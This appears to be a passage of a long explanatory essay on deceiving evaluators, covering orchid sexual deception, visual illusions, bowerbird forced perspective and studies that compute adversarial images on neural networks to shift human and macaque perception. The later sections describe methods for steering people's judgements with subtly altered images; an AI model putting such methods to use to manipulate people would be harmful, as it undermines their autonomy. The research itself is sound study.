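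The avoidance may not have evolved in response to orchids. In many solitary wasps a female mates once, so a male has little reason to return to a place where he has just found one. The review *Orchid pollination by sexual deception* also notes that the avoidance isn't necessarily specific to orchids, and finds little evidence that deception has caused any pollinator species to evolve. Deception may not have caused the bees Vereecken and Schiestl studied to evolve, for example. Males outnumber females in their populations and females are thought to mate only once, so nearly every female probably finds a mate despite the orchids. But this argument covers only females, because a male that ignored the flowers could still gain an advantage over other males.

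### Why males don't become fussier

Lehtonen and Whitehead (2014), in *Sexual deception*, offer an explanation for the males. A male faces the same trade-off as a cuckoo's host, since a stricter rule makes him court fewer flowers but reject more real females. Their model measures success as matings gained per unit of time and energy:

w = (1 − α)p₁ / [(1 − α)(p₁ + r₃(1 − p₁)) + α(r₂p₂ + r₃(1 − p₂))].

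Here α is the share of the apparent females a male meets that are really flowers, p₁ is his chance of accepting a real female, and p₂ is his chance of accepting a flower. The cost of courting a flower is r₂ and the cost of rejecting a female or a flower is r₃, both relative to a real mating, which has a cost of 1.

Suppose half of the apparent females are flowers, courting a flower carries a penalty of 0.5, and the flowers' scent differs from the females' average by as much as females typically differ among themselves.

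| Male | Accepts females | Accepts flowers | Success if rejecting costs 0.2 | Success if rejecting costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undemanding | 99.7% | 97.7% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Choosy | 68.3% | 47.7% | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The choosy male avoids half of the flowers but also turns away nearly a third of the females. He does better only if inspecting and rejecting a candidate takes little time or energy. If the flowers' scent matches the females' exactly, choosiness can't help him, because any stricter rule rejects the same proportion of females as of flowers.

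The model ends with accurate mimics and undemanding males across a wide range of assumptions about how much mimicry burdens the mimic and how much being fooled harms the male. If the burden is small, the mimic prevails even when the harm is very large. Mimicry disappears when both are large. A scent that takes a millionth of a gram of one compound probably takes few resources to make, which may be why most known sexual deception relies on smell.

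At intermediate costs, mimicry evolves only if the deceiver starts out similar enough to what it imitates. The alkenes that most relatives of *Ophrys* already produced would have provided that initial similarity. Lehtonen and Whitehead's mathematical model shows that undemanding males can be a stable outcome, but not that this happened in any particular wasp, because they didn't fit it to any species and they reduced the signal to a single quantity.

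### Sons without fathers

Another proposal is based on how bees and wasps breed. In *haplodiploid* species, fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons, so a female who never mates can still have sons. *Orchid sexual deceit has male wasps in a loved-up frenzy* (2008) reports that more than 90% of the insects pollinating sexually deceptive orchids are haplodiploid. In it, Anne Gaskett suggested that wasted sperm would leave more females unmated, and that these females would produce extra sons, which could pollinate more orchids. Brunton Martin, Gaskett and O'Hanlon (2021) developed this into the hypothesis that haplodiploid insects are ideally suited to withstand the harm of being deceived.

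The 90% figure is weak support without a comparison, because all bees and wasps are haplodiploid and they commonly pollinate other flowers too. It would be stronger support if haplodiploid insects were more common among the pollinators of these orchids than among those of similar orchids that attract insects in other ways.

The population model in *Resilience of haplodiploids to being exploited by sexually deceptive plants* is better evidence. It compares haplodiploid pollinators, whose unmated females can still produce sons, with diploid ones, whose females need sperm to have any offspring. For example, if an unmated female lays 30 eggs, she has 30 sons if she is haplodiploid and no offspring if she is diploid. If orchids take enough sperm to leave some haplodiploid females unmated, the extra sons can make it easier for the wasp and the orchid to survive together.

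However, a population that survives may still be under selection to resist. Haplodiploidy should weaken selection on females to avoid orchids, since an unmated female can still have sons. But a haplodiploid male passes on his genes only through daughters, so he loses as much by running out of sperm as a diploid male would. Haplodiploidy could still affect males indirectly. If extra sons leave each male with fewer receptive females to find, rejecting a real female becomes a more serious mistake, and he may do better by courting whatever smells right.

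The beetle that ejaculates on the South African orchid is another difficulty for the idea that haplodiploid insects tolerate deception better, because beetles generally need sperm to reproduce. This one case doesn't refute the idea, but it does show that an orchid can exploit an insect without the protection of haplodiploidy. Amy Martin, who worked on the sperm study, said in the University of Auckland's *Sexually deceptive orchids and a duped wasp* (2020) that it was an open question whether pollinators adapt to these plants.

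## Optical illusions, and the people and birds that build them

An optical illusion is a picture or scene that makes a viewer misjudge one of its properties, such as size, speed or brightness. Unlike a cuckoo's call or an orchid's scent, most textbook illusions imitate nothing, and nobody gains from the mistake. They show how an evaluator can go wrong while working as it should. People also build illusions for a purpose, and one species of bird may do so too.

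### Why a good estimate can be wrong

The eye gives the brain noisy and incomplete information. When a long edge slides past a small hole, for instance, a viewer sees only the movement at right angles to the edge, because movement along the edge changes nothing in view. Many different movements therefore look the same through the hole, and the brain has to choose between them using assumptions about what is likely.

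Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, worked out what a viewer should see under two such assumptions, that measurements of movement contain noise and that slow movements are more common than fast ones. For movement along a single line, their formula reduces to

estimate = signal × P / (P + N).

Here P is the variance of the *prior*, the spread of speeds around zero that the viewer expects before looking, and N is the variance of the noise. Suppose P is 4, an object moves at a speed of 10 and the signal happens to be accurate. With N = 1 the estimate is 10 × 4/5 = 8. With N = 4 it is 10 × 4/8 = 5. In the model, halving the contrast (the difference in brightness between a pattern's light and dark parts) multiplies N by four, so these two estimates could be for the same object on a clear day and a hazy one.

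A viewer who discounts the signal in this way does better on average. If speeds have a variance of 4 and N is 4, taking the signal at face value gives an average squared error of 4, and the discounted estimate gives 2. For an object moving at 10, however, the discounted estimate has an average squared error of 26. Such objects are very rare in the world that the prior describes, so the viewer seldom makes such large errors. But someone who wants to mislead the viewer can choose one of these rare objects and predict the direction of the error.

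Weiss and colleagues compared their model with published experiments. Viewers consistently judge a faint striped pattern to be moving more slowly than a bold one, as the formula predicts. A more demanding test used a rhombus moving sideways. A narrow one appears to move sideways when it stands out clearly from the background, but diagonally when it is faint. A fat one appears to move sideways, or nearly so, in both cases. The narrow rhombus's sides are almost parallel, so they give little information about its direction, and a slower diagonal movement fits the signal nearly as well as the true one. When the signal is weak, the preference for slow movement therefore makes the rhombus appear to move diagonally.

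Earlier explanations needed one rule for the narrow faint rhombus and another for the rest. The new model has a single adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the spread of expected speeds, and raising or lowering it tenfold did not change the pattern of its predictions.

The evidence for the prior itself is weaker. Weiss and colleagues assumed that slow movements are more common without measuring it, and they set the adjustable number by hand for each experiment. Their basic model did not reproduce in detail how perceived speed changes with contrast, and it fitted better once they added a function that converts physical contrast into perceived contrast. *Speed can go up as well as down at low contrast* (Thompson, Brooks and Hammett, 2006) is a harder problem for the model, because a fixed preference for slow speeds can't explain why a faint pattern would ever look faster.

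Weiss and colleagues mention that the effect of contrast may be why drivers speed up in fog, but later evidence casts doubt on this. *Foggy perception slows us down* (Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues, 2012) reports that drivers in a simulator underestimated their speed when contrast fell equally everywhere. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and when the simulator reproduced this, drivers overestimated their speed and slowed down. An illusion that is reliable on a laboratory screen may therefore reverse in a natural scene.

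### Illusions that the simple formula gets backwards

Wilson Geisler, a vision scientist who commented on the paper when it appeared, wrote that researchers had typically treated such illusions as errors of an imprecise neural mechanism. On this view, illusions are side effects of the brain's wiring. For example, many neurons near the start of the visual pathway respond to the difference between a spot and its surroundings, which would make a grey patch look lighter on black than on white.

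The formula has particular trouble with illusions of size contrast. In the Ebbinghaus display, a disc surrounded by large circles looks smaller than an identical disc surrounded by small ones. If viewers simply used the surrounding circles to judge what size to expect, their estimate should move towards the size of those circles, and the disc among large circles should look larger instead. The Uznadze illusion is the same effect over time, in which a ball looks smaller to someone who has just seen a bigger one.

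A defender of inference can reply that the brain has learned something subtler than an average size. Howe and Purves argued in 2004 that viewers judge a disc by how its size ranks among objects found in similar surroundings in natural scenes. A disc beside large circles then looks small if it ranks low among the things usually found there. This theory still relies on learned statistics, but different ones, and if theorists can choose the statistics after seeing the illusion, they can explain it without having predicted it.

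Wiring and inference can both be part of the explanation. Weiss and colleagues describe what the visual system computes and leave open how neurons do it, so the brain could apply a prior through a particular kind of wiring. They also proposed a test of their account. If one number per person governs all these effects, people who most underestimate the speed of faint patterns should also make the largest errors about the direction of certain crossed patterns.

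Someone building an illusion can work out on paper the errors that follow from a known prior, but has to find quirks of wiring by testing images or objects on viewers, as Tinbergen did with gull chicks.

### Reaching for a disc that looks too big

An illusion is less useful to an exploiter if it doesn't affect the viewer's actions. Aglioti, Desouza and Goodale (1995), in *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand*, claimed that the Ebbinghaus display has little effect on grasping. When someone reaches for an object, their finger and thumb open wider than the object before closing on it, and the widest opening, or *peak grip*, increases with the object's size. In the experiment, people's choice of disc followed its apparent size, while their peak grip mostly followed its real size. The result became a leading argument for the theory that the brain has separate visual systems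 for perceiving objects and guiding action.

The title overstates the findings. *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* (Smeets, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2022) reports that the illusion's effect on grip in that experiment was about 65% of its effect on perception.

The largest test is *The functional subdivision of the visual brain* (Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues, 2016). Four laboratories tested 144 people, following a plan that a journal had accepted before any data were collected. Participants reached for one disc at a time, 28, 30 or 32 mm wide, wearing glasses that turned opaque once the hand had moved 20 mm, so they could not correct their grip by sight. Their grip opened to an average maximum of 69.12 mm when small circles closely surrounded the disc and 67.97 mm when large circles surrounded it at a distance.

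That 1.15 mm difference can't be compared directly with people's judgements of size, because grip widened by only 0.92 mm for each extra millimetre of real disc. The illusion therefore affected grip as much as a real increase of 1.15 ÷ 0.92 = 1.25 mm, or about 4% of a 30 mm disc. People's judgements of size, corrected in the same way, shifted by almost the same amount.

Supporters of the two-systems theory had explained earlier effects on grip by obstacle avoidance. The hand might treat the printed circles as obstacles, fitting the fingers between the disc and the circles when the gap is wide, but opening further to clear the circles when it is narrow. Large circles close to the disc should then produce a wider grip than small circles far from it. Kopiske and colleagues instead found a narrower grip with the large, close circles (68.03 mm) than with the small, distant ones (68.53 mm).

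They also chose pairs of discs that looked nearly equal but differed in real size by 3.9%. People's grips for the two discs differed by about 1%, which matches the slight difference in size they still perceived.

*Do visual illusions affect grasping?* (Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues, 2016) is the same team's reply to criticism from Whitwell and Goodale. It reports that the critics accepted that a single display affects the grip as much as it affects perception, and that obstacles aren't the reason, but objected that a proper test needs two displays side by side, as in 1995. Kopiske and colleagues answered that comparing two discs directly increases the perceived difference by about 50%, while a person grasps only one disc at a time, so the older design made the illusion seem to affect perception more than grip.

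Whitwell and Goodale preferred the evidence from a 1998 experiment, reported in Haffenden and Goodale's *The Effect of Pictorial Illusion on Prehension and Perception*, in which 17 people used finger and thumb to show how large a disc looked, one disc at a time. But this measure gave an illusion of about 4.7 mm, while ordinary matching gave 2.4 mm, and two measures of the same perception shouldn't differ so much.

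Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2023), in *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, ran a version that avoids this fault. They recruited 24 students, and their main comparisons rest on 19. With two displays side by side, the discs had to differ by 2.6 mm on average to look the same size. The finger-and-thumb estimates gave a similar figure, but the illusion had no detectable effect on grip. The team also tracked people's eyes, to test whether the illusion doesn't affect grip because people look only at the disc they are about to pick up. People spent more of their time looking at the chosen disc when estimating its size than when picking it up, yet the illusion still affected their estimates.

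| Experiment | Illusion | Effect on judged size | Effect on grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aglioti and colleagues | Two Ebbinghaus displays | Clear | About 65% of the effect on judgement |
| Kopiske and colleagues | One Ebbinghaus display | About the same as on grip | About 4% |
| Whitwell and colleagues | Two Ebbinghaus displays | 2.6 mm | None detected |

To reconcile such results, Smeets and colleagues propose that the finger and thumb each move to a perceived position on the object's edge, and that the hand doesn't use size at all. On this account, an illusion alters the grip only if it alters where the edges seem to be. The Ebbinghaus display does this, but most size illusions don't. In *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture* (2020), a version of another illusion changed judgements by about 10% but did not affect grasping.

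To test the idea directly, Smeets's group had people touch objects through prisms that shifted the view one way for the thumb and the other way for the index finger. In an earlier experiment, this training had changed people's grip by about 1.2 cm. Twelve new participants had the same kind of training and then showed an object's size with finger and thumb. Their estimates did not change (−0.1 cm, give or take 0.2), so training can alter the grip without altering perceived size. The two groups were small and tested at different times, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of more than a centimetre.

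The newest evidence makes a simple rule even less likely. Bruno and Uccelli (2024), in *Perception—Action dissociations depend on factors that affect multisensory processing*, tested the Uznadze illusion with a baseball, a rubber ball and a marble. Participants first saw or felt one ball, then grasped the rubber ball. Depending on the conditions, the illusion changed their grip, had no effect on it or changed it in the opposite direction. The study had only ten participants, including both researchers, but ten more people repeated the conditions in which participants felt the first ball, with similar results.

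The safest reading is that illusions can change what people do as well as what they say they see, but that a change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the other. Smeets and colleagues note that the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one object look larger, affects how hard people lift an object but not how wide they open their hand to grasp it. Anyone using an illusion to produce a particular movement would have to test its effect on that movement.

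### The great bowerbird's court

The male great bowerbird of northern Australia builds an avenue of upright sticks, with a court of pale stones, bones and shells at its end. A female stands in the avenue and watches him display over the court. Endler, Endler and Doerr (2010), in *Great bowerbirds create theaters with forced perspective when seen by their audience*, found that males put smaller objects near the avenue and larger ones further away.

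This makes the objects look more similar in size from where she stands. A 2 cm shell half a metre from her eye and a 4 cm bone a metre away both span about 2.3 degrees of her view. If all the objects were the same size, one twice as far away would look half as big, and that shrinkage is a cue to depth. Without it, the court may look shallower than it is, and the male on it may look larger. Film-makers and architects use the same trick, which they call *forced perspective*.

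The researchers tested whether the gradient was an accident, for example because males dropped heavy objects wherever was easiest. They reversed it, moving the large objects close to the avenue and the small ones farther away. The males restored the original direction within three days, and after two weeks the courts differed little from how they had started, which shows that the birds maintain the arrangement.

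Kelley and Endler (2012), in *Illusions promote mating success in great bowerbirds*, then found that males whose courts gave the female a more even view mated more often. The evenness of her view predicted mating success better than the steepness of the gradient did.

No one has shown that a female misjudges the male's size, or that she mates because of it. She may simply like an even pattern, or the pattern may hold her attention for longer. The pattern might also be a reliable sign of the male's quality. In other work from the same year, Kelley and Endler found that males differ consistently in how good a perspective they create, and a male who makes an orderly court might have good eyesight, a good memory or time to spare. In that case the score v that she gives the court would track the male's worth u, and the court would not be an exploit, even if it did distort her view. To separate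 these explanations, an experiment would have to change the male's apparent size without changing the neatness of the court.

A male bowerbird can use only objects he can carry, and he can't control the light. But his avenue fixes where the female stands, which matters because forced perspective works only from roughly one place. Athalye and colleagues, by contrast, had to design their turtle to fool a classifier from many angles.

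### Stripes that make drivers slow down

Road engineers have tried to exploit the misjudgement of speed that Weiss and colleagues studied. In a common design, they paint bars across the lane on the approach to a junction, with the gaps between bars getting shorter. A driver who keeps a steady speed passes the bars more and more often, and may feel that the car is accelerating. At 20 metres per second, a driver passes 2.5 bars a second when they are 8 metres apart, and 5 a second when they are 4 metres apart. To keep passing 2.5 bars a second, the driver would have to slow to 10 metres per second.

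Gordon Denton developed the idea in Britain in the 1970s, first in a simulator and then on the approach to a roundabout in Scotland, where speeds fell. In a wider trial of yellow bars, published by Helliar-Symons in 1981, speed-related accidents fell by more than half. Such counts can overstate the effect, because authorities tend to treat places that have just had an unusually bad run, where accidents would probably have fallen anyway.

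It's also unclear whether the illusion is what slows drivers. Godley, Triggs and Fildes (2000), in *Speed reduction mechanisms of transverse lines*, tested bars in a driving simulator and found that evenly spaced ones, which can't suggest acceleration, slowed drivers about as well as bars that grew closer together. The bars may act partly as a warning, or make the driver's speed easier to perceive, in which case they improve the driver's judgement instead of distorting it. This hardly matters for safety, but it affects whether the bars count as a successful exploit, since a driver who slows down because a junction is coming has understood the road correctly.

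### Finding new illusions by computer

People discovered most of the classic illusions by accident or by patient drawing. In *The Art of Deception*, Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2025) used diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. When they gave the models classic illusions of brightness and colour, the models' internal representations shifted in the same direction as human perception. They then used the models to create new illusions in realistic scenes, and confirmed in tests that these misled people too.

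A generator trained on pictures has no retina and no evolutionary history, so the errors it shares with people give some support to the view that these illusions come from the statistics of images. The shared errors also mean that the generator can serve as a surrogate model for human vision, at least for brightness and colour. Other researchers have gone further by optimising images on neural networks to change what people see.

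Models don't share every human error, however. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures on altered versions of familiar images, including well-known illusions. The models tended to give the answer that was right for the familiar version. They averaged about 17% accuracy on counting questions, such as how many stripes an altered sports logo had. A model that calls two circles equal because its training data described the Ebbinghaus illusion may not be susceptible to the illusion, so its answers are a poor guide to what would fool a person.

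### How large the errors get

The errors in these experiments are modest. The Ebbinghaus display changes apparent size by about 4% when people see one disc and by perhaps twice that when they compare two, and Bruno and Uccelli put the visual Uznadze illusion at 10% to 20%. In the speed formula, P/(P + N) always lies between 0 and 1, so extra noise can at most make a moving object seem to stand still. Errors in direction can be larger. In one experiment that Weiss and colleagues reanalysed, a viewer saw certain faint crossed patterns moving about 55 degrees away from their true direction.

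A small error can change what someone does if the decision was close. A slight misjudgement of speed can change whether a driver brakes for a bend when the driver is nearly sure that the car is slow enough, but a 4% illusion will not change someone's choice between discs of 20 mm and 40 mm.

Most illusions also affect one property at a time. The disc that looks too large still looks like a disc of the right colour in the right place, and the viewer doesn't want it more. A cuckoo's call, by contrast, acts on a judgement that directly controls how much food the parents bring.

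Knowing about an illusion seldom removes it. In the experiment by Whitwell and colleagues, people picked up the disc after each finger-and-thumb estimate and so felt its real size, yet their estimates still followed the illusion. The knowledge does let people distrust the impression and check it, for example by measuring a disc with a ruler or looking at the speedometer while driving. A female bowerbird has no instrument, but she could walk onto the court and look at it from the other side.

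## Images computed to mislead human viewers

Computing an image to mislead a person is harder than computing one to mislead a neural network. Nobody has written down the calculation by which a human brain turns pixels into an answer, so a program has no gradient to follow. Researchers therefore compute the images on artificial neural networks, used as surrogates for the brain, and then test whether the images also change people's answers. The first experiments changed few answers, but experiments five years later used a better surrogate and changed most of them.

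### A glimpse of a sixteenth of a second

Adversarial images made to fool one network often fool others, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, reasoned that an image that fools many networks might fool a person too. They computed each image against ten networks at once. Starting from a photograph of a cat, for example, their program repeatedly moved every colour value by 2 levels, in whichever direction made the ten networks together more confident that the image showed a dog. Each value, on a scale from 0 to 255, stayed within 32 levels of the original. The team kept only the images that fooled all ten networks.

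They also added a blurring layer to the front of each network to make its input a little more like that of the human eye, which sees sharply only near the centre of gaze. A change to fine detail near the edge of a picture could change a network's output but be invisible to a person. The layer removed such detail, so the search could not rely on it.

Thirty-eight people looked at the centre of a screen, saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, and pressed a button to say whether it showed a cat or a dog. Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Ten noise patterns followed each picture to cut short further processing. The pictures were shown briefly because people with more time get nearly all of them right, which would make a small effect impossible to detect.

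An altered picture might cause errors only because the alteration damages it. So the team also tested each alteration upside down, which kept its size and texture but meant it no longer lined up with the photograph. In another condition, neither of the available answers was right. For example, people saw an aeroplane that the program had altered towards "dog" and had to choose between cat and dog. If the alteration only damaged the picture, they would choose each answer 50% of the time.

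For all three groups of pictures, people chose the intended wrong answer significantly more than half the time. When one answer was right, they made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals or the pictures with upside-down alterations, although the difference from the upside-down versions was borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). The networks were far easier to fool. On two that the team had not used to design the alterations, the alterations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, and the upside-down ones at most 1.5%.

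The effect depended on people seeing the pictures only briefly. With more time, they could tell what most of the pictures showed, although one picture of a cat still looked like a dog. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that extra time lets the brain's feedback connections, which their networks lacked, correct the first impression.

### Choices with no time limit

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appears to be the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They found that the alterations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. Another 50 people, given unlimited time, mislabelled 13.5% of the altered images of cats and dogs and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers concede that the effect may be partly due to the size of the change, since 32 levels can hide the features that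 distinguish a cat from a dog.

They avoided this problem by asking questions that had no correct answer based on the original photograph. People saw two nearly identical versions of one picture, such as an omelette, and took as long as they liked to choose the one that looked more like a cat. The changes were at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. The table shows how far people's choices shifted from 50% in the direction the networks predicted, averaged over the four sizes of change.

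| The two versions | People | Shift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A cat altered to look more like a cat, and the same cat altered to look less like one | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| An omelette altered towards "cat", and one with the same alteration mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| An omelette altered towards "cat", and one altered towards another category | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

Each version of the experiment has a weakness that the others address. In the first, altering a cat photograph to make it more cat-like to the networks might just have sharpened it. In the second, the mirrored alteration might be less noticeable, and people might pick whichever picture looked more distorted. In a separate test, the altered pictures did look more distorted, but this didn't account for people's choices. The third rules out any general preference for one picture, because people answered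 differently about the same pair when the question changed. But asking which omelette looks more like a cat is odd, and people may have interpreted the question in different ways.

The smallest changes had a small but reliable effect. At 2 levels, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time in the third version, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to design the images. Detecting a bias of 2 percentage points takes about 4,900 judgements, assuming the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. When people were asked only to name what an altered picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

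Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a weak effect on each person can still be reliable across a population, and that a program can automatically produce altered images in large numbers. If a million people were evenly split over a choice, a shift of 2 points would move 20,000 of them. But the experiment created that even split by making the two pictures almost identical. People choosing between two politicians or two brands usually have other reasons for their choice, which would outweigh so small an effect.

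Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of both studies, draws a more alarming conclusion in his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. He showed his audience one of the pairs with changes of 2 levels and estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the predicted picture. He warned of "manipulative superstimuli targeted at us", computed from a person's online history. The experiments support a weaker conclusion, because they changed which picture people thought more cat-like but did not test what people wanted, bought or believed. Elsayed and colleagues had proposed a more relevant test, training networks on people's ratings of how trustworthy faces look and then altering faces to raise or lower those ratings. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues still listed trustworthiness as an open question.

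### What people and networks have in common

The bias shows that people and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns. One explanation is that convolutional networks, the usual type, are built somewhat like the visual part of the brain, with small filters that each process one patch of the image. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this by also designing images with self-attention networks, which compare every part of an image with every other part and lack this resemblance to the brain. Both kinds of image biased people, and those who saw the two side by side more often chose the one from the self-attention network as looking more like a cat, dog, bird or bottle.

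A shared architecture therefore can't be the main reason. The researchers conclude that both people and networks have learned *higher-order statistics* of natural images. These are regularities that involve many pixels at once, such as the way an outline continues past a gap, rather than simpler properties like average brightness or contrast. Their self-attention network relied more on shape than their convolutional one did, and the alterations computed from it followed the edges in the photographs more closely.

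The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The difference in edge strength between two images correlated only weakly with people's preference (0.16), and how far an image swayed a network correlated with how far it swayed people at 0.13 to 0.29. Ruling out one explanation also doesn't show which regularities are responsible.

### Hardened networks as guides

If ordinary networks use many patterns that people ignore, most of a computed alteration has no effect on a human viewer. Adversarial training should reduce this problem, because a network hardened this way can't depend on patterns that small changes would erase. A program has to change something sturdier, such as an outline or a patch of fur, to alter the network's answer. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* whether hardened networks are therefore better guides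 to what changes a person's answer.

They measured the size of a change by its *l2 norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If every value changes by d, the norm is d × √150,528, or about 388d. The largest budget the researchers emphasise, 30, therefore allows an average change of 30 ÷ 388 ≈ 0.077 per value, or about 20 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. This is more than the largest change in the experiments without a time limit and less than the 32 levels allowed in the 2018 experiment.

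Unlike a cap on each value, a limit on the norm of the change lets the program alter some values much more than others. If it alters only a tenth of the values, it can change each of those by about 0.24, nearly a quarter of the full range.

A budget of 30 is also roughly where random noise begins to harm people's object recognition, according to the supplement to the published paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. A random change of length 30 typically moves the picture only about 0.08 along any one direction chosen in advance, while a computed change can move it the full 30.

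The researchers used four versions of one network design, ResNet-50. They left one ordinary and hardened the others against changes of up to 1, 3 or 10. For each photograph, a program followed the network's gradient for up to 2,000 steps to produce an altered picture within the limit on change. Making 100 pictures took about five minutes on one graphics processor. The search used no data from people.

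The researchers recruited 119 people online to judge the pictures. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds with no noise patterns after it, and people chose from nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Each session also included ten easy trials with a blue circle or triangle. The researchers used errors on these trials to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected the other results for this.

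In the first test, the program only had to drive the network away from the right answer. When it used the network hardened at 3 and a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. The network hardened at 1 worked less well, and the one hardened at 10 needed a larger change for the same effect. Pictures made with the ordinary network had almost no effect. The disruption changed little when viewing time varied between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so unlike the 2018 effect, it doesn't depend on hurried viewing.

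In the second test, the program aimed for one particular wrong label. People chose that label about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 11%. As a comparison, the researchers moved each photograph the same distance towards a real picture from the target category, and this produced no effect. The program also worked on starting images of kinds that the network had not trained on:

| Starting image | Answers matching the chosen label |
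|---|---|
| Photographs from the same collection as the network's training images | 60% |
| Other photographs of the nine categories | 51% |
| Assorted photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

The noise figure should be read with caution. The researchers say the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing for some labels, so people may have chosen the closest of the nine labels without seeing much of an animal.

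The method still steered people's answers, though less strongly on average, when the researchers replaced the nine labels with nine new animals and gave the program only the network's average internal response to 60 pictures of each animal. It could also partly split people's answers between two labels, such as frog and bird, but it struggled with three at this limit on how much an image could change.

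People needed a change about twice as large to be disrupted as much as a second network of the same kind. Gaziv and colleagues take this as a sign that a better model of human vision would find smaller changes that work as well. Hardened classifiers also disagreed with human judges about Reznik and colleagues' pictures, which is further evidence that such networks are imperfect stand-ins for human vision.

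The ordinary network's failure may not contradict the earlier studies, which used mostly ordinary networks and did bias people. Those studies combined several networks to make the alterations transfer better, and they measured small shifts in deliberately difficult choices. A shift of a few percentage points would hardly show in a nine-way choice with the real animal still plainly visible and its name on a button.

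### Fooled, or reporting what the picture shows

A person who sees an altered photograph of a dog and answers "bird" has not obviously made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people give the original photograph, and assume that a small alteration doesn't change what the picture really shows. They admit that this is philosophically awkward, because an altered photograph no longer records any scene. They ask whether the altered cat that looked like a dog even when people viewed it without a time limit is a cat that fools people or has become a picture of a dog.

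The argument for saying that viewers are "fooled" is that the changes are small. In Gaziv and colleagues' collection, two natural photographs are typically about 130 units apart. A budget of 30 is less than a quarter of that distance, so by this measure the altered dog is still much closer to the original dog than to a typical photograph of a bird. Blending the dog photograph 30 units towards a real bird doesn't make it look like a bird to people, so the program's changes are much more effective than moving towards an example.

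But pixel distance is a poor measure of what a picture shows. A budget of 30 allows 900 values to change from 0 to 1, because √900 = 30. Changing all three colour values in 300 pixels is enough to draw a thin white outline of a small fish on a black square. The picture would be no further from the plain black square than the altered dogs are from their originals, but nobody would say that a person who saw a fish in it had been fooled.

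The viewing times also suggest that people are reporting what they see. Mistakes caused by hurried processing should fade when people look for longer, as they mostly did in 2018. The disruption from pictures made with hardened networks persisted at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, as one would expect if the picture contained a bird's features. However, the researchers reported this check only for pictures that drove people's answers away from the original category, and even the longest viewing time was under a second.

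The participants also had to choose from a list of nine animals, so a person who saw a strange, feathery dog could not say so. An earlier dispute concerned the same weakness. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate which label a machine would give to an image designed to fool it, and concluded that people and machines rely on some of the same features. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, answered that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. They argued that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

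That criticism applies less to the targeted results of Gaziv and colleagues, where 60% of answers matched the targeted label out of nine options, mostly for photographs that originally showed something else. Still, it means the 60% shouldn't be read as the share of people who believed they were looking at a photograph of a bird.

For the strong effects, it seems more likely that people correctly report features that the program painted in. For the faint ones, choosing one of the two omelettes is not a mistake, because neither is a cat.

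Whether the altered dog counts as an exploit depends on what the viewer is trying to judge. If the viewer wants to know which animal the picture looks like, the high score for "bird" is justified. If the viewer wants to know what stood in front of the camera, the picture deceives in the same way as a skilful photomontage, though with a smaller change than an artist would probably need. An experimenter could learn more by letting people describe the pictures in their own words, or by asking them which animal was there before the editing. Elsayed and colleagues suggest tasks with an objective answer, such as mathematical questions, where nobody could say that the alteration had changed the correct answer.

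### Steering cells in a monkey's visual cortex

Measuring changes in brain activity avoids the problem of interpreting answers. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to control the activity of chosen sites in macaques' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Electrodes implanted in three animals recorded about ten usable sites at a time.

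Each experiment took two days. On the first day, the researchers recorded the sites' responses to 10,000 or more photographs. Overnight, they fitted a hardened network to those responses to predict how each site would respond to any picture. A program then altered new photographs to raise the activity of one site, or a chosen combination of sites, without changing the activity of the others. On the second day, the researchers showed the monkey the original and altered pictures and compared the sites' responses.

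The alterations typically moved a site's activity in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations (σ) of its normal response, or about two-thirds of its normal range of roughly 4σ. One site that fired between 54 and 294 times a second for ordinary photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones. For single images, the intended effect was about 2.6 times as large as the side effects. Most of the alterations were nearly invisible to the human eye.

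In three of the four experiments behind the 2.7σ figure, the researchers mostly tested combinations of sites that the model had predicted would be easy to move, which tended to favor the method. Even so, the model generally overestimated how far the monkeys' responses would move, though it correctly ranked which combinations would be easier.

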